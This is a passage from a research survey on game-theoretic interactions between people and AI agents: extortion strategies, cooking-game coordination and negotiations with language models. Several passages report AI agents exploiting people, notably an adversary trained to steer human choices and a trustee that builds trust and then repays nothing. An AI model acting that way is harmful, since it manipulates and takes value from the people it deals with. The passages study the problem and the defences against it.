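A player can demand only so much, because the other player must still gain something by cooperating. As the factor grows, the other player's best possible score falls towards 1, the score for mutual defection. A factor of 1 divides the surplus evenly. One strategy with this factor is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

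Whether to resist an extortioner depends on whether it might change its strategy. If it might, the situation resembles the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing hurts both sides but may lower the demand. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only leaves the victim worse off. Software that nobody is monitoring is always committed in this way, which a person would find hard to match.

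### Do people give in to extortion?

The theory predicts that people who want money will learn to cooperate fully with an extortioner. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program and earned ten cents a point, so a round of mutual cooperation paid the student €0.30. The researchers didn't tell the students that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last.

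Two of the four programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and the other two were generous. A generous program also enforces a fixed relation between the scores, but when they fall short of the mutual cooperation payoff, the program takes the larger shortfall. Average earnings with the stronger version of each type, excluding a €10 attendance fee, were as follows.

| Over 60 rounds | Program | Person | Together |
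|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €11.52 | €7.65 | €19.17 |
| Strong generosity | €14.22 | €16.78 | €31.00 |

The extortioners earned more than the people they played, as the theory implies they must, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated.

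This resistance cost people money. For every 10-point drop in a person's cooperation rate, the strong extortioner lost about 2.9 cents per round and the person lost 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half the participants reported that a concern for equality had influenced them. But habit may explain part of the resistance. People cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. An extortioner defects often, so people who return what they get will cooperate with it less, even if they never decide to punish it.

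Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) got a different result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* by changing two conditions. They had 256 students in China play against the same strong programs, some for 60 rounds and others for 500. They told half the students that the opponent was a fixed computer program and the other half only that it was a "fixed opponent".

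The extortionate program outscored the generous one only in long games where people knew they were playing a program. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds it averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have scored under full mutual cooperation. In long games where people didn't know they were playing a program, their cooperation with the extortionate program fell over time.

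Extortion is hardest to detect from the joint score when it works best. The equations relating the scores imply that people earned about 1.65 per round with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program. Their score was 40% lower with the extortioner, but the joint score was only about 9% lower (4.59 instead of 5.02).

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to learning and fairness. People need time to work out that cooperating pays against an opponent that randomises, and they seem to demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. But under this design, people may instead have given in because they realised that resistance was pointless, as Press and Dyson reasoned. "A fixed computer program" conveys both that the opponent is a machine and that it will not change, whereas "a fixed opponent" could just mean the same opponent throughout. Either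 way, telling people that they faced a program was one of the two conditions necessary for extortion to succeed, although such disclosure might be expected to protect them.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

An extortion strategy assumes only that people will come to do what benefits them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an agent that learns its model of people from data. They first collected people's choices in a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by trial and error against this simulated person, because real people would have been too slow for the hundreds of thousands of training steps the adversary needed. Finally, they ran the adversary against new participants, while the network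 kept track of each person's history.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might hide a reward. The adversary was designed to steer them toward one square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each. It used a model of human choices built from 484 people's data. Another 157 people played against the adversary and chose its target square 70% of the time. In simulations, it did this mainly by placing the other square's rewards when the model predicted that the person wouldn't choose that square. In another task, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. By rearranging when the rare shapes appeared, the adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. It did so using a model of people in general, with no information about the individual player.

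In the third task, a trust game, the players had gains to divide. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to send back. For example, if the investor gave 10 units, the trustee received 30, and if the trustee then returned 10, each side ended up with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two trustees on the same model of human behavior. One played against 209 people and tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid a lot early on to gain investors' trust, then cut repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. The other played against 155 people and tried to make total earnings equal. It repaid more, and people invested more with it as the rounds went on. The first trustee earned significantly more, while the second had a smaller gap between its own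 earnings and the investor's.

The two trustees had the same knowledge of people and differed only in the reward their designers chose. The human's share of the gain therefore depends heavily on what the agent is trying to maximise, and not only on how well it predicts people. The researchers compared the selfish trustee only with the fair trustee and with random repayments, so we don't know whether it left people worse off than a human trustee would have. The experiment also needed fresh data for each task. Language models may remove that obstacle if they predict people well without special training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests them on 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, persuasion and other strategic games.

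### Language models that stick to their own option

Some of today's language models have behaved like Stackelberg leaders, though nobody designed them to. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in a game called Battle of the Sexes. Two players each pick one of two options and get nothing unless they match. If both pick the first option, one player gets 10 and the other gets 7. If both pick the second, these payoffs swap. People often solve this by taking turns.

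GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between the options. When the researchers asked it to forecast the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, but it didn't act on that forecast.

| Over ten rounds | GPT-4 | Partner | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take turns | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| GPT-4 insists and the partner always gives in | 100 | 70 | 170 |
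| GPT-4 insists and the partner keeps alternating | 50 | 35 | 85 |

The joint score drops only when the partner doesn't give in, and then GPT-4 loses too. Commitment pays only against someone who adapts.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before making its own, it began to alternate from round 5. They then had 195 people play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, against either the ordinary version or the predicting one. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played against the predicting version earned more and matched its choice more often. The prediction benefited the human here because the model used it to accommodate its partner.

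Newer models vary a great deal. In tests of the same game between copies of a model, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found fairly similar coordination rates, between 0.62 and 0.85. But that measure pools six games, and a high rate could mean either turn-taking or one side always getting its way.

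The models differed far more in games where cooperating requires a sacrifice, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and then never in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini's pattern resembles the selfish trustee's, which also built up trust and exploited it at the end. But these two models played only against fixed programs, so the results don't show what they would have taken from a person.

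Such figures change with the model version and the size of the payoffs, so they shouldn't be treated as a model's character. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so size may account for much of the fall. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. All five models they tested changed how often they cooperated, often in opposite directions. At the smallest scales, every model cooperated more when its instructions described it as selfish than when they described it as cooperative. A company that checks how an agent shares gains would need to repeat the check for each new version, using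 payoffs like those the agent will meet in use.

### When people exploit the machine

An agent that reliably cooperates is also predictable, and people can take advantage of that. Karpus and colleagues reported in 2021 that people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, yet cooperate with it less and feel less guilt about exploiting it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) summarise this finding and note that this "machine penalty" is clearest in games that people play only once and without talking. AI negotiators may face a related penalty when the other side knows they are AI. Similarly, people earned more than the generous programs did in the earlier experiments.

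Anwar and Georgalos tested this in longer relationships with their own experiment, in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17. A lone defector got 37 and the other player 0. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Without any conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. The AI cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first.

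Exploiting this AI wasn't profitable for long, because it retaliated and kept punishing for longer than people do. Its behaviour was closest to tit-for-tat. Against a strict tit-for-tat player, someone who always cooperates can expect 150 points per game, while someone who always defects averages 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each later one). If the AI had cooperated unconditionally, constant defection would have earned 185. People therefore have a good reason to exploit an AI that won't retaliate, which leaves its owner worse off.

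One chat before each game raised people's cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the difference was borderline significant and had largely faded by the last three games. The most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally with the AI but play tit-for-tat with a human. The readiness to exploit machines that Karpus and colleagues found therefore varies, and it may matter less for chatbots, which talk, than for the silent partners in many laboratory games.

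GPT-5.2 didn't take advantage of that trusting pattern, but a partner trained like the selfish trustee could. Anwar and Georgalos found that people kept their promises to cooperate almost every time but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A good model of human behavior would include both facts.

### What limits exploitation

Punishment is the most direct defence, and how much the punisher loses depends on the game. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, when a person resisted the strong extortioner, it lost 2.6 times as much as the person did. At the bridge, the ratio is less favourable. A human who goes when the AI car also goes loses 11 points compared with yielding, and the AI loses 14, only 1.3 times as much. Punishment can still be worthwhile. If the human goes in more than about 11 of every 100 encounters, an AI that always goes earns less than the 2.5 points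 per encounter it would get from taking turns. The human loses 121 points over those 11 refusals. If the AI responds by taking turns, the human gains 1.5 points per encounter and recovers the loss after 81 more encounters.

Refusing offers works only if the AI adjusts to that particular driver. If a company trains one policy on thousands of drivers, a single driver's refusals hardly change it. A driver who refuses bears the full cost, while all drivers share any improvement, so few have a reason to refuse. This seems to be one of the larger differences between bargaining with a person and dealing with a system that serves many people at once.

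Punishment also fails if the extortioner cares more about winning than about its own score. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played each other, and those who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players did. They came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for competitiveness. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. An AI agent rewarded in training for beating the other side would have a similar incentive to put up with punishment.

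Wang and colleagues conclude that people can't escape an extortioner of this kind unless they can quit the game. But the option to end a relationship helps whoever holds it, including an extortioner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes games in which one player had more power than the others, including the power to replace a partner. Powerful players who turned to extortion earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A platform that can easily replace any one worker or customer resembles the powerful player more than the partner. Extortion succeeds less often among players without such an advantage. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in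 games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In other games, cooperation collapsed.

People can defeat a model of their behavior by being unpredictable, sometimes with little loss to themselves. In the game with two squares, someone who chose by tossing a coin would pick the adversary's target half the time and collect 25 rewards on average, however the adversary arranged them. The loss is much larger at the bridge, where a driver who goes at random in 20 encounters out of 100 wipes out most of the AI car's advantage but ends up with −120 points instead of 100. Errors in the model also give people some protection. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm against their model of human players, it got only 58% of choices onto its target, compared with 76% for the adversary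 built for people.

Learning helps whichever side has time to use it. Someone who quickly learns which choices are rewarded is easier to lead, and extortion works best when the extortioner adapts more slowly than its partner. Learning across a whole population may have the opposite effect. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated an ultimatum game in which proposers offer either half the money or a tenth, and people copy whoever earns more. Adding AI receivers that refused low offers made the simulated people fairer, while adding AI proposers that always offered half did much less. When people almost always copied the higher earner, the AI proposers had no effect, and making fairness the norm took about 58 AI receivers alongside 100 human ones.

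The most effective agent in the model, which this section might lead a reader to distrust, predicts the least each receiver will accept and offers exactly that. Receivers who insist on half therefore get more than those who would accept a tenth, and people who see this begin to insist on more too. The model assumes that the AI reads every person perfectly and that people can see what others earn. In private negotiations they usually can't, so a person who accepts too little has nobody to copy.

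People also have to notice that something is wrong. An extortioner behaves much like an ordinary player who returns favours, with a slight bias towards itself, so no single move reveals the extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for detecting extortion from a record of play. For adversaries of the kind that Dezfouli and colleagues built, *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes an audit that tests whether a schedule of rewards is steering people's choices. Both methods need a record of many interactions, which the company running the system is much more likely to have than the person dealing with it.

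## Who does the work in shared tasks

In *Overcooked*, the players share every reward, so they divide only the work. Which player does more of the carrying, or keeps adjusting to the other's habits, depends a good deal on the partners the agent trained with.

### How agents learn to cook with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of the game that later researchers adopted. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. They can move, stand still or use whatever is in front of them, but they can't talk. In Forced Coordination, one of the five kitchens, neither player can finish a soup alone. In another, Counter Circuit, one player can do everything, but a pair works more efficiently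 if one passes onions across the counter to the other.

The simplest training method is self-play, in which an agent learns by trial and error with a copy of itself. Self-play produced programs that beat the best humans at go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players, so an agent that relies on its partner behaving exactly as it does will often fail with people. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents served far fewer soups with humans than with copies of themselves. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a circular path, these agents usually played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

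Carroll and colleagues then recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a neural network to imitate the players, and used this human model as a new agent's practice partner. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The new agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. It was also more likely to follow the person's lead. It tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when going to collect a soup.

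Collecting human data is slow and expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a varied pool of artificial partners instead. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each developed its own habits, and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to play well with all 96 versions, a method they call fictitious co-play. The early versions stood in for unskilled partners. Without them, soup deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7. In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soups than any of the alternatives, and people preferred it.

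Neither the partners in the pool nor Carroll and colleagues' human model learned while the agent trained with them, so the agent had to adapt. It had little to gain from leading a partner that never learned to follow. Both methods should therefore produce agents that adapt to people, at least to the kinds of behaviour encountered in training.

Researchers have since used *Overcooked* in more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner the agent has never met. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives that count and reports that almost all of this work varies the partners but not the kitchen. Some researchers question what kind of variety an agent needs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions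 and cooks only tomato soup, even though it takes extra moves. An agent trained by fictitious co-play spoiled this plan because its practice partners had all learned to pursue the highest score. Other researchers have moved to language models, which work with people in real time in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), in a kitchen where orders expire and beef burns.

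Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens in training. They tested six agents with 73 people, in two kitchens that were new to their own agent. Their agent scored highest, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others. Improving the joint score has therefore also helped the human partner somewhat, although none of these training methods directly optimizes for that.

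### Why a shared reward doesn't spare the human

Each of these agents learns to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_t),

where s_t is the state of the kitchen at time t, a_t and h_t are the agent's and the human's actions, and R is the shared reward. The methods differ in the partners and kitchens over which they average this sum. R counts soups, and nothing in it falls when the human has to do more to make them.

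Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pots limit a team to six soups per round. Each soup takes four trips, three with onions and one with a dish, so the team needs 24 trips. If each player has time for 18, the agent can make anywhere from 6 to 18 trips and leave the rest to the human. The team earns 120 points however the two divide the trips. The reward discourages the agent from making fewer than 6 trips, because the human couldn't make up the difference and the team would lose soups. Between 6 and 18, the agent has no reason to prefer one division of the work to another.

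Accidents of training may then determine who does the work. In one of the kitchens Carroll and colleagues used, training worked poorly when the agent started from a particular position, and the resulting agent left most of the hard work to the human model. A shared reward gives the agent no reason to burden its partner either, so an accident could equally leave the agent with most of the work.

A developer could subtract a penalty for every trip the human makes. With a very small penalty, the agent in the example would make all 18 trips it has time for. With a penalty above 5 points, the team would do better to skip the sixth soup, because the penalties for the human's last four trips would exceed the 20 points the soup earns. To choose the penalty, the developer has to decide how much human effort a soup is worth.

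The human's efforts to adapt can also make the agent look better. In Cramped Room, the smallest kitchen, self-play agents always carried a finished soup along the same path, even when a person was standing in it. People learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated human, which couldn't learn. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants similarly described partners that "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

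### When an agent ignores offers of help

The hand-offs that Biswas and colleagues counted have a precise definition. The researchers describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. Picking up an onion from the counter requires an onion to be there, and putting one down makes that true. Two actions are interdependent if different players perform them and one supplies what the other requires:

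add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action).

Here "add" is the set of facts the giver's action makes true, "pre" is the set of facts that must hold before the receiver can act, and ⊆ means the first set is contained in the second.

Some of these hand-offs achieve nothing, so the researchers count one as constructive only if it meets two conditions. The object must end up serving the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup. The giver must also never get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before, so passing an onion back and forth doesn't count.

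The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The students played with four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which had all learned from a varied pool of partners. FCP stands for fictitious co-play, and HSP comes from the work on the tomato lover. Cooperation was optional in the Counter Circuit kitchen and required in Forced Coordination. The table gives averages for each kitchen, with Counter Circuit first.

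| Agent | Points | Constructive hand-offs | Human-started hand-offs the agent didn't take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76, 57 | 1.9, 11.4 | 70%, 38% |
| MEP | 50, 44 | 0.9, 8.7 | 82%, 40% |
| HSP | 41, 61 | 1.4, 12.1 | 81%, 41% |
| FCP | 23, 35 | 1.0, 7.1 | 98%, 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the hand-offs that people started. The score barely reflected this because it correlated only weakly with constructive hand-offs there. COLE, one of the agents, earned more points in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination, with about a sixth as many hand-offs.

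Even agents that had to adapt to their practice partners did less well than one might expect, and Biswas and colleagues attribute this to how those partners behaved. An agent that tries leaving an onion on the counter gains nothing unless its partner happens to use it, so agents in training rarely explore this strategy and tend to settle on working alone. An agent that learns from a pool of such partners gets little practice at accepting help.

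A further test suggests how much people were adapting. Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook. FCP and HSP used none of them, and their teams scored zero. With human partners in the same kitchen, FCP averaged 23 points and HSP averaged 41. Unlike the script, people could change their strategy when the agent ignored them, and presumably did.

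The percentages probably overstate how often the agents ignored an invitation. The method counts any onion placed on the counter as a possible hand-off, but people may put one down just to free their hands. Even in Forced Coordination, where the players depend on each other for every soup, more than a third of the attempts failed. The difference between the two kitchens is better evidence than either percentage alone.

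To find out whether people did more of the work, researchers have to measure what each player contributes. Ignored offers don't show this, because an agent that leaves a person's onion on the counter may be fetching its own and making most of the soups.

### Measuring the human's share

Biswas and colleagues list earlier studies that recorded how long people and robots stood idle, what share of the tasks each completed, and how many productive actions each took. They object that these measures don't show whether the people and robots depended on each other's actions. That criticism is fair if the aim is to detect teamwork, but for measuring how much of the work each does, their contributions are more informative than the hand-offs between them.

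In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds in Cramped Room with a self-play agent and counted who delivered each dish. They analysed data from 23 of these people. The team's score did not change significantly over the 20 rounds, but the humans delivered a growing share of the dishes. Pairs of humans, by contrast, improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez think the people playing with the agent were probably learning too, but the agent played so well on its own that their learning didn't show in the score.

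The constant joint score clearly conceals a change in who does what. People seem to have taken over deliveries in place of putting onions in the pot, so the result isn't clear evidence that their burden grew. Someone who delivers every dish while the agent fetches every onion may be doing less than half the work. Participants also earned three cents per dish delivered, which may have made delivering seem more valuable. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive experiment.

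Even a simple measure can be hard to interpret. Strouse and colleagues recorded the share of time each player spent moving and treated more movement as a sign of good coordination, because a blocked player has to stand still. A researcher interested in burden could read the same figure as the amount of walking each player did. Idle time is also ambiguous, since a player standing still may be resting or waiting for the other to move.

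Counts of actions also leave out the mental work of adapting. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023) compared people who had to keep adapting to a helper agent with people who followed a fixed plan. The first group took 93 seconds and the second took 46. Those who had to adapt also reported higher mental demand, and described the effort of deciding what to do next and working out the agent's intentions. People found the fixed plan more efficient and less frustrating. An agent that often changes its behaviour may therefore add to its partner's burden, even if it is meant to help.

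### What people want from an AI partner

If people cared only about the score, the division of work might not matter much to them. The cooperative card game *Hanabi* is a useful test of this. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few kinds of hint. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people played four games with one AI agent and four with another, then rated each as a teammate. Participants earned a dollar for each point in their average score, so they had a financial reason to care about it.

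The correlation between a team's score and the human's rating of the teamwork was 0.35. One of the eight agents played at random, and without it the correlation fell to 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Two measures that require no human players, the variety of an agent's actions (0.30) and its average score with other versions of itself (0.23), did slightly better. None of these correlations is strong, so Siu and colleagues mainly showed that the score is a poor guide to what people want, and did less to identify what that is.

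People reacted badly to moves that looked senseless. Siu and colleagues estimate that if an agent made one more move in a hundred in which it discarded a card it knew to be playable, its teamwork rating would drop by 9 points, or about a quarter of the scale. That extrapolates beyond the data, because apart from the random player, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of moves when playing with other AI agents. But it fits how participants used a button for marking questionable moves. When they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI had known the card was unplayable 43% of the time.

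In *Overcooked*, people's preferences have followed the score more closely. Strouse and colleagues' participants liked the highest-scoring agent best. But they also preferred an agent trained on a human model to one trained in a group of learning agents, even though the two delivered similar numbers of soups. A plausible explanation is that people react mainly to incompetence when agents differ widely in skill, and give other qualities more weight when they don't.

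One such quality is control. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played *Overcooked* with three versions of the same agent. In the first, they could encourage or discourage two of the agent's behaviors, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In the second, they could see these settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden. At equal scores, people rated the controllable version 1.6 points more effective and 1.4 points more enjoyable than the hidden one on a 21-point scale. Each rating rose by about 1.2 points per extra dish, so control mattered about as much as serving one more dish.

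People rated the controllable version as more effective and more enjoyable than the version with visible, fixed settings, and most chose it as their partner for a final round. They found it no more predictable, so information about the agent doesn't explain all of their preference.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictable partners. It could also be a preference for a clear division of labour, because an agent that only handles onions leaves the deliveries to the human.

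### Is half the work a fair share?

Comparing the human's workload with an equal split is difficult because many people may not want an equal split. The most obvious reason to work with a machine is to do less. Others may want to do more than half because they enjoy the task or prefer to do it their own way.

In *Play fair*, Wahn and Wiese (2025) studied how people divide work when the choice is entirely theirs. Participants tracked six moving targets among 19 identical objects. They chose how many to follow themselves and left the rest to a partner, and the team earned a point for each target that either of them identified correctly. The researchers told participants that the partner was a person in another room, but it was a program that never made a mistake. Of the 24 people in the analysis, 18 said they had aimed for an equal split out of fairness.

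In an earlier experiment with the same task, participants knew their partner was a computer and gave it more than half of the targets. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), so it is only suggestive. Participants gave the supposed human easier targets than they gave the computer, and that difference was significant.

Perceived ability, as well as fairness, may explain why participants gave the computer more work. Most thought that the human could track about four targets and the computer more than six, although both were equally accurate. Giving more work to a partner who seems more capable is sensible whether or not that partner is a machine. Either way, people seem comfortable doing less than half the work when their partner is a computer.

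An equal split is therefore a poor general standard. It may be better to compare the work people do with the work they would choose to do if they could divide it themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez's controls come close to offering that choice. The participants who took over the deliveries in Cramped Room may have been happy to do so, but those who kept stepping out of a self-play agent's way probably weren't.

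### Training agents to cooperate

Developers can also change what the agent learns to maximise. Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive hand-offs to the reward:

modified reward = task reward + 0.3 × teaming reward.

They retrained three of their four agents this way for 5 million time steps. Constructive hand-offs increased steadily during training, but hardly increased among agents trained on the original reward. The task reward stayed about the same. Agents may therefore be able to cooperate this way with little loss in team performance, although these results are preliminary and come from training without human partners.

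The bonus rewards hand-offs whether or not the work is divided fairly. An agent could earn it by standing next to the pot while the human fetched every onion, since each onion passed across the counter would count as a hand-off. The bonus would solve the problem of ignored offers, but it might still leave the human with most of the work.

Another approach is to prepare agents for partners who learn. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a kitchen with three possible recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from each player. The players can't discuss which one to make. The researchers started with simple partners that each stuck to one recipe, trained a second group of agents to adapt to them, and then trained the NestRL agent to work with the second group. The practice partners were fixed programs at every stage, but those in the last stage had learned to change their behaviour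 in response to the agent's.

In a study with 25 people, teams with NestRL completed 80% of rounds, compared with 52% for teams with the strongest alternative. The NestRL teams' success rate rose over successive rounds, while the other teams' stayed flat. People also felt less time pressure with NestRL (4.9 on average, compared with 6.6) and rated it as more adaptive. A team's joint score can therefore rise while the burden on people falls, at least as measured by time pressure.

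Tests with simulated partners show how NestRL achieved this. The second group of agents had learned to wait and see which recipe their partner chose. NestRL had practised with agents that wait, so it learned to choose first, and did so in about 80% of rounds. Its partner then adopted the same recipe 84% of the time. Other agents chose first in only 23% to 46% of rounds and often ended up in deadlock. NestRL also adapted to partners that could make only some of the recipes. It picked up one ingredient to see how they would react, and when the ingredient didn't suit them, it switched 61% of the time.

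NestRL thus became a leader in the game-theoretic sense because its training partners adapted to it. This doesn't harm the human when every recipe earns the same reward and the person doesn't mind which one they cook, but the tomato lover would mind. The researchers plan to extend the method to partners whose goals only partly agree. An agent that had learned to choose first could then choose whatever suited it best and rely on the human to follow, as the AI car does at the bridge.

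## Negotiations between people and language models

Each side in a negotiation has its own payoff, unlike in the cooking games, where every soup is worth the same to both players. A negotiator can raise that payoff by finding a deal that is worth more to the two sides together (creating value) or by taking a larger share of the deal's value (claiming value). In their PieArena tests, Zhu and colleagues measure value creation by the total pie, which is the sum of the two surpluses, and value claiming by the pie share.

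When a buyer and seller bargain only over price, the total gain from a deal is fixed, and any dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller. When they bargain over several issues, they can increase the total by trading concessions on issues they value differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter and a job candidate are about to sign a contract that gives each a surplus of 5 points. Letting the candidate work from home would add 6 points to the candidate's surplus and take 2 from the recruiter's, raising the total by 4. The salary then determines how they divide those 4 points.

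| Contract | Candidate | Recruiter | Total pie | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Working from home, same salary | 11 | 3 | 14 | 79% |
| Working from home, salary 4 points lower | 7 | 7 | 14 | 50% |
| Working from home, salary 7 points lower | 4 | 10 | 14 | 29% |

In the last row, the recruiter takes the whole gain and one point more. The candidate may still sign, because 4 points is better than no job. The last three contracts would score the same on a test that recorded only the two sides' combined points.

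### Business students against GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargain with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The two sides exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds, and neither knew the other's payoffs or alternatives. They negotiated the price of a property in one test and a job offer with several terms in the other. About 92% of the sessions in each test ended in a deal.

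| | Property price | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | In class, during the final lecture | Take-home final assignment |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Extra preparation | None | Coaching on deals with several issues |
| GPT-5's set-up | Half with extra planning prompts, half without | Always with extra planning prompts |
| Negotiations in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
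| Students' average pie share | 39.7% | 53.8% |

The planning prompts made GPT-5 keep a running estimate of what the student wanted, in effect a simple model of the person, and set itself a goal for each round. They made little difference to the property negotiation. GPT-5 took significantly more than half of the pie with or without them, and the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

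The students' 53.8% in the job negotiation is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.27). They were coached immediately before the assignment on exactly the kind of trade-off the job offer required, but the effect of the coaching can't be isolated because the setting, the student's role and the number of issues also changed, and no uncoached group did the same negotiation. Students working at home may also have taken more time or found outside help. In the property negotiation, the students were always the sellers, so their 39.7% includes any disadvantage that sellers have in that scenario, whoever plays them.

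Zhu and colleagues interpret the job result as a sign of the model's skill, since the students could not reliably beat it even with a course and special coaching. That interpretation is fair, but 40 negotiations may be too few to detect a modest advantage for either side.

Shares of the pie don't account for its size, which a model may help increase. In a similar job scenario, 23 pairs of students reached 87% of the largest possible total on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%. If a student and GPT-5 together created as much as two GPT-5 agents do, the student would need only about 45.5% of the pie to match half of what two students create. A student who got 39.7% would fall short of that pre-AI baseline, and one who got 53.8% would be well above it. This comparison is rough because it combines different scenarios and assumes that a mixed pair creates as much as a pair of models.

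Without the planning prompts, some models created significantly less value than the students did. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80% of the maximum, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached 75%. With the prompts, they rose to 90% and 86%, and no model tested was significantly worse than the students. The prompts helped much less with models that were already strong.

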